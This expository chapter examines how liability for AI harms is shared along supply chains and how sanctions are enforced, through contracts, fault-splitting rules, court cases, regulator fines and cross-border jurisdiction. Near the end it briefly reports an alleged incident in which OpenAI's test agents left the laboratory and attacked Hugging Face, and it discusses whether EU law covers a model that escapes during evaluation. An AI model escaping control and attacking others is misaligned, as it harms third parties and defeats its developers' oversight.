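Outsiders can reconstruct part of the chain from public documents. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) ran Google searches on 36 large model providers for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. They collected more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them, such as supply deals, investments and partnerships. The resulting data cover about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped those that rarely appeared.

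The network is highly concentrated. The best-connected tenth of firms account for about 80 per cent of ties between companies, and the figure for AI models is about 85 per cent. The extraction seems reliable. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, they confirmed 45 completely, found one error, and could not find sources for the other four. Coverage is a bigger problem, because searches that start from large model providers will naturally put them at the centre, and private deals do not appear. The percentages also count relationships, so they are a poor measure of market share.

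A victim's lawyer could use such a map to look for defendants beyond the nearest firm. One entry shows that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The map also includes 852 organisations up to two steps downstream of OpenAI. But a press release announcing a supply deal does not prove that the supplier's model produced a particular answer, and it rarely shows which firms agreed to bear the losses.

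### Contract terms that move the loss

Firms usually settle that question in the contracts between them. A *disclaimer* is a clause in which the provider declines to promise that its product works correctly. A *cap* limits how much the customer can recover from the provider. An *indemnity* is one party's promise to cover the other's losses if somebody else sues.

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 public documents, mostly terms of service, that governed nine AI coding tools in February 2026. The providers typically gave users the rights to the code and left them responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful. Anthropic's consumer terms capped the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid, whichever was greater. JetBrains, Replit and Cursor required users to indemnify them. Cursor's clause covered unauthorised use,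 breaches of the law and content that the user submitted, while JetBrains's covered claims about the user's inputs and outputs more generally.

Contracts can also shift losses from customers to the provider. OpenAI promised to indemnify business customers against certain claims over what its models produce, unless they had disabled or ignored its safety features, and it excluded test versions of its services. Large customers can negotiate unpublished terms. Small ones generally have to accept the standard terms because, as Cobbe and colleagues explain, they depend on the provider much more than it depends on any one of them.

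With narrow exceptions, these terms bind only the customers who accept them. Suppose a small firm uses a coding agent to write software for electric gates, and a faulty gate crushes a passer-by's arm, causing her $2 million in losses. She never agreed to the agent's terms, so the cap does not limit her claims against the gate firm or the agent's provider, but she still has to prove that each is liable.

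The contract leaves the loss with the gate firm, whichever firm pays her. If the gate firm pays and asks the provider to contribute, the provider will rely on the cap and offer perhaps $100. If the provider pays, it can use an indemnity as broad as JetBrains's to demand the money back from the gate firm. But if the gate firm has only $50,000, the provider can recover no more than that and has to bear the rest. If she cannot prove a case against the provider, she can collect at most the gate firm's $50,000.

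Someone who uses a chatbot directly is in a weaker position than the passer-by, because they have probably accepted terms that cap damages. The cap may still not bind them. American sales law presumes that limiting damages for personal injuries caused by consumer goods is unfair, though a court might decide that an online chatbot is a service rather than a good. The EU's product directive overrides such caps.

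A contract also cannot settle a firm's legal role. Under European data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the *controller* and has most of the duties, while a *processor* only follows the controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI providers tend to describe themselves as processors even when they use customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's Court of Justice looks at what a firm does, whatever its contract calls it, but it can do so only after somebody brings a case or opens an investigation.

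### When one of the liable firms is bankrupt

Suppose a court awards a victim $10 million and finds the developer 30 per cent responsible, the integrator 50 per cent and the deployer 20 per cent. The integrator is bankrupt and pays nothing. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the victim collects $3 million from the developer and $2 million from the deployer, and loses the other $5 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the whole $10 million from either solvent firm, and the two firms then have to settle the integrator's share between them.

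| Rule | Victim collects | Developer bears | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability only | $5m | $3m | $2m |
| Joint and several, developer pays first and can reclaim only the deployer's own share | $10m | $8m | $2m |
| Joint and several, solvent firms split the missing share in proportion | $10m | $6m | $4m |
| Joint and several for financial losses only ($6m of the award) | $8m | $4.8m | $3.2m |

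The last row follows California's rule for most negligence cases. Liability is joint for financial losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. The calculation assumes $6 million in financial losses and $4 million for pain and suffering. The victim collects all $6 million for financial losses but only $2 million for pain and suffering, because the integrator's half is lost.

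Several liability is harsh on the victim, who was not responsible at all and had no say in choosing the integrator. Joint liability seems harsh on the deployer, which was only 20 per cent responsible and might have to pay $10 million at first, but the deployer and the developer both chose to do business with the integrator. Joint liability also gives the developer a reason to check its customers' finances or require them to carry insurance, because it might have to pay their shares.

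Under several liability, a firm can also save money by blaming a firm that is not in court. In some American states, a jury can assign part of the fault to someone the victim has not sued. If the developer persuades the jury to shift 20 of the developer's 30 percentage points of fault to an unidentified data supplier, the developer owes $1 million and the victim's total falls from $5 million to $3 million. Under joint and several liability, the same argument would not reduce what the victim can demand from the developer, as long as the developer remained liable at all.

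Someone still has to decide on the percentages. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides making and using an AI system into layers, from choosing what the system should optimise to supervising it after release. Each party's share would depend on how far its deliberate choices shaped the harmful output and on how foreseeable that kind of harm was. In the chatbot example, the integrator, which chose to give patients advice about drugs and left out the check, would get a larger share than the company that trained a general model. This helps to rank the parties, but it isn't precise enough for a court to determine whether the developer's share is 20 or 30 per cent. Hilbert acknowledges that courts have always divided fault by a rule rather than by measuring exact probabilities.

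### Suing past the nearest firm

An American lawsuit filed in 2023 tests whether a victim can hold a company further up the supply chain liable. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, saying that its tools for screening job applicants discriminated against him. Workday was not the employer, and federal discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. The employers could answer that they had only followed the software's recommendations.

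In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the discrimination case against Workday to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, from the law firm Akin, explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The degree of automation counted against Workday, because a program that merely sorted applications as the employer asked would be harder to describe as an agent. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), from the law firm Seyfarth, reports that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability and that the federal agency enforcing employment discrimination laws supported the agent theory.

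According to Fox, Chambers and Hackerott (2024), in *OFCCP Week In Review*, Lin rejected the other grounds for holding Workday liable and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. That left claims of *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it. Hilbert writes that the court held Workday liable, but the court found only that the claims were plausible enough to continue.

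In 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. Workday said in its filings that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its system, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights, a law blog. At that scale, being able to sue the vendor helps victims because they would otherwise have to sue each employer separately. The figure includes applications from people of every age and from people whom employers would have rejected anyway, so it doesn't measure the number of victims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can still try to show, after the parties exchange evidence, that the applicants' situations are too different for one case.

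Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but Lin rejected it, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law to continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Three years after Mobley sued, no court had yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

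Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death went further up the supply chain. She sued Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot, as well as Google and the start-up's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The two had worked on chatbots at Google before founding the company, and they returned to Google in 2024. In May 2025, Judge Conway kept both Google and the founders in the case. According to Hilbert, Google stayed because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks, although it had not deployed the chatbot.

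Keeping Google in the case mattered because Florida largely abolished joint and several liability in negligence cases in 2006. If the judge had dismissed Google and a jury had then found it 40 per cent responsible, Garcia could not have collected that 40 per cent from Character Technologies. The parties did not publish the terms of their January 2026 settlement, so outsiders cannot tell what Google or the founders paid, if anything. Conway's ruling is also weak authority for future cases, because she decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would be enough to let the case proceed.

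Neither theory easily applies to a company that sells a general model to thousands of customers. The case against Workday depends on employers having delegated a particular decision to it, and the case against Google depended partly on its knowledge of a particular risk. A model developer that knows little about its customers' plans can deny that it was delegated such a decision or knew of such a risk. This gives developers a reason not to investigate, because a firm that asks its customers what they intend may later have to explain why it sold to them. Negligence law weakens that incentive by also considering what a careful firm would have found out, but the victim then has to prove what the developer should have asked.

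### Paying from a common pool

Hilbert proposes borrowing from the American Superfund law of 1980, under which the government can clean up a polluted site and then bill the companies that sent waste there. Each company is strictly liable and may owe the entire cost unless it can show that its part of the damage is separate. Under a similar rule for AI, the victim would receive compensation early, and the companies, which hold the records, would argue about their shares afterwards. The patient would not need to know whether the integrator's instruction or the training data had done more to cause the wrong answer.

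Such a rule can be very expensive for minor contributors. Suppose a $10 million award falls on a pool of 100 firms, one of which wrote a small tool for cleaning up text. Its fair share is 0.5 per cent, or $50,000, but proving this would cost $150,000 in lawyers and experts. The firm would therefore be better off accepting any settlement below $200,000, even one nearly four times its fair share. A firm that had contributed nothing would pay up to $150,000 to avoid proving it. Volunteers who maintain free software might stop publishing it.

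Congress faced this problem with polluted sites. In 1986 it encouraged early settlements with minor contributors, and in 2002 it exempted many that had sent less than 110 gallons of liquid waste or 200 pounds of solid waste. An AI law would need a similar threshold, but nobody has a measure of contribution as simple as gallons. Exempting firms that earn little from a product would protect volunteers but also careless start-ups.

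Other differences weaken the analogy further. A polluted site stays where it is, and shipping records often show who sent waste there, whereas an AI supply chain can change between one answer and the next. Superfund pays for cleaning up land and restoring natural resources but does not compensate people whom the pollution made ill. Lawmakers would have to add that compensation, which matters most to the patient.

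Hilbert also mentions the American fund for vaccine injuries, which avoids the question of shares. A tax on every dose pays for it, and about 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A levy on model providers could pay for a similar AI fund. If the industry is as concentrated as the map of supply relationships suggests, a tax authority could raise much of the money from a few dozen companies, though people who run downloaded copies of a model would pay nothing.

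However, a flat levy does not reward care. Suppose two developers each have $1 billion in annual sales and pay a 0.5 per cent levy, or $5 million a year. One causes $2 million of harm a year and the other $8 million. The careless developer pays $3 million less than the harm it causes, the careful one pays $3 million more, and neither would pay less if it made its model safer. Hilbert therefore recommends such funds to supplement fault-based lawsuits. The fund could pay the patient first and then sue the careless firm, but it would have to work out which firm that was.

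## When the responsible party is known and within reach

A sanction should be easiest to impose when the defendant is known and has an office and plenty of money in the country where the case is heard. In the formula for the expected sanction, identification and the court's power are then certain, and money is no obstacle. But a defendant can appeal for years or refuse to pay until forced to. The two sides may also settle before the court rules, or one employee may be the only person punished.

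### Ireland's uncollected fines

Privacy law has an unusually clear record of what happens after a regulator finds a violation. Meta, TikTok, Google and many other technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission polices their use of personal data for the whole EU. By September 2026 it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, or less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

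The regulator publishes the status of every fine. In April 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* listed 35 of them:

| Size of fine | Number | Total | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1m | 23 | €3.8m | 20 fines, €3.1m |
| Over €1m | 12 | €4,034.5m | 1 fine, €17m |

Councils, universities, health bodies and banks received most of the small fines, and nearly all of them paid. Eleven of the twelve large fines, on Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, were under appeal, and those eleven made up 99.5 per cent of the total value of the fines. Meta paid the twelfth, which was €17 million.

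Irish law explains most of this. A fine does not become payable until a court confirms it. If the company does not appeal, the regulator must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, and only then can it send a notice demanding payment within 28 days. Even this step can be slow. The regulator fined Sligo County Council €29,500 in November 2024, and no court had confirmed the fine 17 months later. If the company does appeal, the regulator cannot collect anything until the appeal ends.

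Large companies therefore gain from appealing even when they expect to lose. Suppose a company earns 5 per cent a year on its money and expects an appeal to last eight years. Delaying payment of a €1.2 billion fine, the size of Meta's largest, for that long reduces its cost to about €810 million in today's money, if the law adds no interest. The saving of nearly €390 million would cover very large legal fees. A council that delayed paying a €50,000 fine for the same period would save about €16,000, which might be less than its legal fees.

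Some of the appeals also cannot proceed until others are decided. In August 2021 the regulator fined WhatsApp, which Meta owns, €225 million, after the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, had settled its members' disagreement about the case. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision in the EU's General Court, which ruled that the company had no right to do so. In February 2026, four and a half years after the fine, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, overturned that ruling and sent the case back, having decided only that WhatsApp could bring the challenge (*WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, 2026).

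Other companies' cases depend on the answer. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Data Protection Commission* how Ireland's Court of Appeal tied one of Meta's appeals to WhatsApp's. In 2026 the Irish Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal in LinkedIn's challenge to its €310 million fine of October 2024, but only on preliminary issues (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026). Google, which the regulator fined €403 million in September 2026, went to court in November.

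None of these companies has refused to pay a fine that the courts confirmed. The regulator told reporters that it did not consider any of its fines uncollectable (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026)). Companies can end up paying after long delays. In July 2026 the EU's highest court dismissed Google's last challenge to a €4.1 billion antitrust fine, eight years after the European Commission imposed it (The Irish Times' *EU top court dismisses Google fight against record €4.1bn EU antitrust fine* (2026)).

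An appeal against a European Commission fine, unlike one against an Irish fine, does not suspend the duty to pay. A company that appeals must pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so it gains much less from a slow court. Ireland could adopt the same rule without speeding up its courts. The drawback is that a government may have to return the money. Intel paid a €1.06 billion fine in 2009, and the Commission had to pay it back after the General Court annulled the fine in 2022.

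Appeals can hold up orders as well as fines. In April 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million because staff in China could access European users' data remotely, and ordered it to suspend the transfers unless it complied with the law within six months. TikTok appealed on 11 grounds, according to *The TikTok Decision*, from the law firm Arthur Cox. The High Court upheld the fine in June 2026 but sent the suspension order back to the regulator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, notes that the order was the part that mattered commercially, and that TikTok can keep moving the data in the meantime. Fourteen months after the decision, TikTok had lost on the law but had not had to change what it was doing.

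### A debtor who says he will not pay

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls. In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, fined him $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all state criminal charges in June 2025, and he then told the Associated Press that he would not pay the fine.

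Kramer lives in the United States and nobody disputes who arranged the calls, but collecting the money is difficult. The FCC cannot seize a debtor's money itself. It has to ask the Justice Department to sue, and the department generally has only five years to do so. Between 2015 and early 2019, the FCC ordered robocallers to pay $208.4 million and collected $6,790.

Delay and refusal therefore have different effects. Meta's appeals will end with a court either confirming or cancelling its fines, and its assets in Europe will make a confirmed fine hard to avoid. Kramer can avoid paying without a court ruling in his favor if the government never sues him.

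Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million in August 2024, a month before Kramer's fine became final. It had a stronger reason to settle than Kramer did, because a telephone company has to keep dealing with the FCC.

### Orders that took effect quickly

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and accused the company of not telling officials about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days.

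Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in penalties to state and federal authorities, a trivial sum next to the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the business, which it stopped funding as a taxi service in December 2024. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. The department could take them away without first winning a lawsuit, so any delay would have cost Cruise money, whereas in Ireland delay works against the regulator.

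Italy has tried both an order and a fine against OpenAI. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy almost immediately and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for how it had trained and run the service. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

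An unpaid fine of this kind is weak evidence of an enforcement gap. If the authority had no right to impose it, OpenAI owed nothing and the appeal worked as it should. The same could be true of some of the Irish fines, so nobody can yet say how much of the €4.5 billion companies actually owe.

Small claims can also move quickly. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could book a flight and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this argument as an early test of a deployer's responsibility. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the defence in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay C$812 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply. The sum was too small to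 justify an appeal, and Moffatt had needed no lawyer because the tribunal handles small disputes online.

### One conviction after a death in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at about 45 miles an hour and was more than 100 metres away. A car at that speed can brake to a stop on a dry road in about a third of that distance.

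The software tracked the victim until the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the crash.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days, and the family's lawyer did not disclose the terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). A fast settlement spares a grieving family years of litigation, but no court then decides what the company did wrong.

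Slow courts also reduce how much a victim in need of money can hold out for in such settlements. Suppose a family has an even chance of winning $10 million, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The family gains by accepting anything above $4 million, and the company gains by paying anything below $6 million. If appeals would postpone payment for five years, and the family has to borrow at 15 per cent to pay its bills, the least it would accept falls to about $1.5 million. A company that can borrow at 5 per cent would still pay up to $4.9 million.

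The criminal case took much longer. Local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the file to a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, that county's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), reported "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, without giving reasons. Polk also recommended an expert study of what Vasquez could have seen from the driver's seat. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, partly because it had stopped putting a second employee in the car.

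### The moral crumple zone

Before prosecutors charged anyone, Elish (2019) used the crash in *Moral Crumple Zones* to illustrate how the nearest human operator in an automated system may absorb the blame, even if they had little control. Elish argues that this protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a collision. A few days after Herzberg's death, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges.

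Elish finds the same pattern in older accidents. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error, although no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level that the operators misjudged. In aviation, certifiers treat an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, the failure is attributed to the pilot. Yet decades of research show that people are poor at suddenly taking over from a machine that normally works.

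Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. The technicians had no way to know about the error, and the story became public only after months of investigation. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly after a sudden, highly publicised accident in which they could have intervened.

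Vasquez had a brake and a steering wheel, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, so it is hard to call her a mere scapegoat. But the NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and failure to guard against their growing complacency, and it attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, so the idea of a crumple zone explains who was punished better than it explains the finding of fault.

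Elish writes about how the public sees blame, not legal liability, and the result has a more ordinary legal explanation. A prosecutor has to prove a specific crime, usually including what the accused knew or ignored. An hour of video from inside the car is good evidence of that for one driver, but it is harder to prove against a company whose poor safety culture is the sum of many small decisions by many people. Uber still paid the family an unknown sum, and Arizona's governor stopped it from testing in the state.

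### A jury that could blame both

A civil jury, unlike a criminal one, can divide fault into percentages. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

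The jury set compensation at $129 million and put most of the blame on the driver, McGee, who had settled separately and whose share was $86 million. Under Florida's several liability, Tesla owes only its own share, about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brings Tesla's total to about $243 million, far more than McGee's share.

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. It announced an appeal on the day of the verdict, and has argued that punitive damages cannot exceed three times its share of the compensation, which would cut the total to about $170 million. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. In the United States, a defendant usually has to post a bond or other security to stop the winner from collecting during an appeal, so the victims should be paid if the verdict survives, but at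 least seven years after the crash.

### Orders and results compared

| Party | What authorities ordered or the parties agreed | What took effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Private settlement, no criminal charge | Settlement, sum unknown | 11 days after the crash |
| Rafaela Vasquez | Three years' supervised probation | The sentence | 5 years 4 months after the crash |
| Tesla | About $243m | No payment yet known | 6 years 3 months to the verdict |
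| Cruise | Suspension of driverless permits | The suspension | 22 days after the crash |
| Air Canada | C$812 | Airline said it would comply | 15 months after the booking |
| Steve Kramer | $6m fine | Nothing by June 2025, when he refused to pay | 8 months to the fine |
| Lingo Telecom | $1m settlement | Company agreed to pay | 7 months after the calls |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023 | Stop processing Italians' data | Withdrawal of ChatGPT for four weeks | About a day |
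| OpenAI, Italy, 2024 | €15m fine | Nothing, because a court annulled it | 15 months from fine to annulment |
| Meta, Ireland | €1.2bn fine | Nothing so far | 3 years 7 months since the fine |
| TikTok, Ireland | €530m fine and suspension of transfers | Neither by the June 2026 ruling | 14 months from decision to ruling |
| Google, EU antitrust | €4.1bn fine | Court rejected the last challenge | 8 years from fine to ruling |

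The quickest results came where the authority could close a market or withdraw permission, and where the sum was small or the defendant wanted to end the matter. Most of the large sums that defendants contested are still in dispute. Twelve outcomes are too few to separate the effect of the sum's size from that of the kind of sanction, since hardly any of the large cases involved a permit.

### Suits and investigations still to come

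OpenAI now faces cases that will test how well the American legal system works against a rich domestic defendant. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. California sued on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging, in Blycha and colleagues' summary, that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety.

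The states have some advantages over an injured person. They can pay for long litigation, and under consumer protection law they can often seek penalties for each misleading statement without proving how it hurt a particular customer. They also tend to settle. Texas sued Meta in February 2022 for collecting people's facial data without consent, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years without admitting wrongdoing. If OpenAI's cases end like that, the company will have been sanctioned, but no court will have ruled on whether its safeguards were adequate.

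Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, and €15 million, or three quarters of a year's sales, for one with €20 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Because the Commission imposes these fines, a company that appeals should have to pay provisionally or provide a guarantee, and the Irish rule will not apply.

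It is less clear whether the powers cover the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exclusion covers the tests in question. On their reading, a company has no obligations under the Act for what an unreleased model does in an evaluation, even if the model escapes and attacks someone.

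One good reply is that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from developing them as well as from selling or using them, a duty that would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Another is that the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to leave the laboratory. Much may depend on whether any model involved was already on sale. If one was, the exclusion would be much harder to invoke.

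Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Any fine would probably take a long time. Under a similar law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed a €120 million fine two years later. The Commission could restrict access to a model sooner, which would probably worry a provider more than a fine.

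### Why the public cases are a skewed sample

The table can't be used to calculate how often AI harms lead to sanctions. Private settlements leave no finding, and the terms that families such as Herzberg's and Garcia's agreed to are not public. Clear cases are also the most likely to settle, since neither side gains from a trial whose result both can predict, so close cases are overrepresented among verdicts. Most people who lose a few hundred dollars to a chatbot's mistake never complain, and Moffatt's claim became famous partly because so few people pursue one.

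The time a case takes also distorts the sample. Suppose a regulator imposes ten fines on the same day, and five companies pay after six months while the other five appeal for eight years and then pay. A study of the completed cases two years after the fines would find an average wait of six months, but the true average is four years and three months. AI cases are mostly recent, so the ones that have ended tend to be those that ended quickly.

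The Irish list avoids some of these problems because it includes every fine, paid or not. But it covers only one regulator and one area of law, and it leaves out investigations that ended without a fine. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news reports, so it usually misses harms that no journalist reported and any sanctions that followed.

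## Bringing a foreign defendant before a court

Most of the defendants in those cases lived or had offices in the country trying to sanction them. The firm whose program gave tenfold overdoses had its office and money abroad, so the families faced several obstacles before a judge could consider what had gone wrong. The earlier calculation gave a court a 0.6 chance of having power over the firm. That figure might be the product of a 0.9 chance that the families deliver the court papers properly, a 0.8 chance that the court finds it has power over the firm, and a five-in-six chance that it keeps the case instead of sending it to another country.

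### Making rules, trying cases and enforcing orders

A state's power to make rules reaches further than its power to try cases or enforce judgments. The EU's AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world that put a system on the EU market, and foreign firms whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A Brazilian firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for a Spanish client may have duties under the Act even if it sends no one to Europe.

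The power to try a case is narrower, because most courts require some link between the defendant or the dispute and their own territory. A state can generally enforce an order only within its own territory. Spanish officials cannot search the Brazilian firm's office or freeze its account in São Paulo unless Brazil lets them. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but it left states much freer to make laws and try cases about events abroad. As a result, a firm can break a law that no local court can apply to it, or lose in a court that cannot seize its property.

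### Serving the papers

A lawsuit generally cannot proceed until the claimant has formally delivered the documents to the defendant, a step called *service*. More than eighty countries have joined the Hague Service Convention of 1965, under which each country names an authority to receive foreign court papers and pass them on to the defendant. China does not accept service by post from abroad, so papers for a Chinese company go through the Ministry of Justice with a Chinese translation.

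In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese AI company MiniMax and a Singaporean affiliate in California over Hailuo AI, which generates images and videos of the studios' characters. Specialists told the studios that serving the defendants could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. In December the judge threatened to dismiss the case because the 90-day federal limit for service had passed. That limit does not apply to service abroad, but judges still expect claimants to make an effort to serve the defendant.

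The companies' American lawyers then agreed to accept the court papers on their behalf, the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in March 2026. A defendant that agrees to this in an American federal court can still argue that the court has no power over it, so MiniMax gave up little except the chance to delay the case.

Claimants can lose far more time by choosing the wrong procedure. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook content moderator, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya in May 2022. His lawyers believed they needed no permission to serve Meta abroad, because it already operated in Kenya. The judge disagreed, and Motaung did not get permission until January 2024. When other moderators sued Meta in the same court in March 2023 and asked for permission at the start, a judge granted it within three days.

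A foreign authority cannot block a case forever by doing nothing. Under the Convention, countries may let their courts rule against an absent defendant if at least six months have passed since the claimant sent the papers and no certificate of delivery has arrived despite every reasonable effort to get one. The United States allows this.

### When an American court has power over a foreign firm

The US Constitution limits which defendants a court can try. A court with *general jurisdiction* over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. A court with *specific jurisdiction* can hear only claims connected with what the company did in the court's state or, in some federal cases, in the country as a whole.

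In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), Argentinians sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military dictatorship kidnap and torture workers. The Supreme Court ruled that Daimler's large sales in California through its American subsidiary did not give courts there general jurisdiction over it. A company is normally subject to general jurisdiction only where it is "at home", meaning where it is incorporated or has its main place of business. A Chinese or French AI developer is therefore almost never subject to general jurisdiction in the United States, however many Americans use its model.

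The victim has to rely on specific jurisdiction instead, and *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) shows how weak that basis can be. Robert Nicastro lost four fingers in New Jersey to a metal-cutting machine made by an English company. The company sold its machines through a distributor in Ohio and attended trade shows in several American cities, but at most four of the machines reached New Jersey. Six of the nine justices held that New Jersey's courts could not hear his case against the company. Four of them thought the company had aimed at the United States but not at New Jersey. The other two thought a single sale in the state was too little under earlier cases, and they declined to write a new rule for modern commerce.

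*Ford v. Montana* (2021) made it easier for victims to sue a company in a state where it does a lot of business. Two Ford cars had crashed, one in Montana and one in Minnesota. Ford had originally sold both cars in other states, so it argued that its business in Montana and Minnesota had not caused the injuries. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Ford, because the company advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states. A claim only has to "relate to" the company's local business, and the victim need not prove that the business caused the harm. The Court expressly left open how to treat internet transactions.

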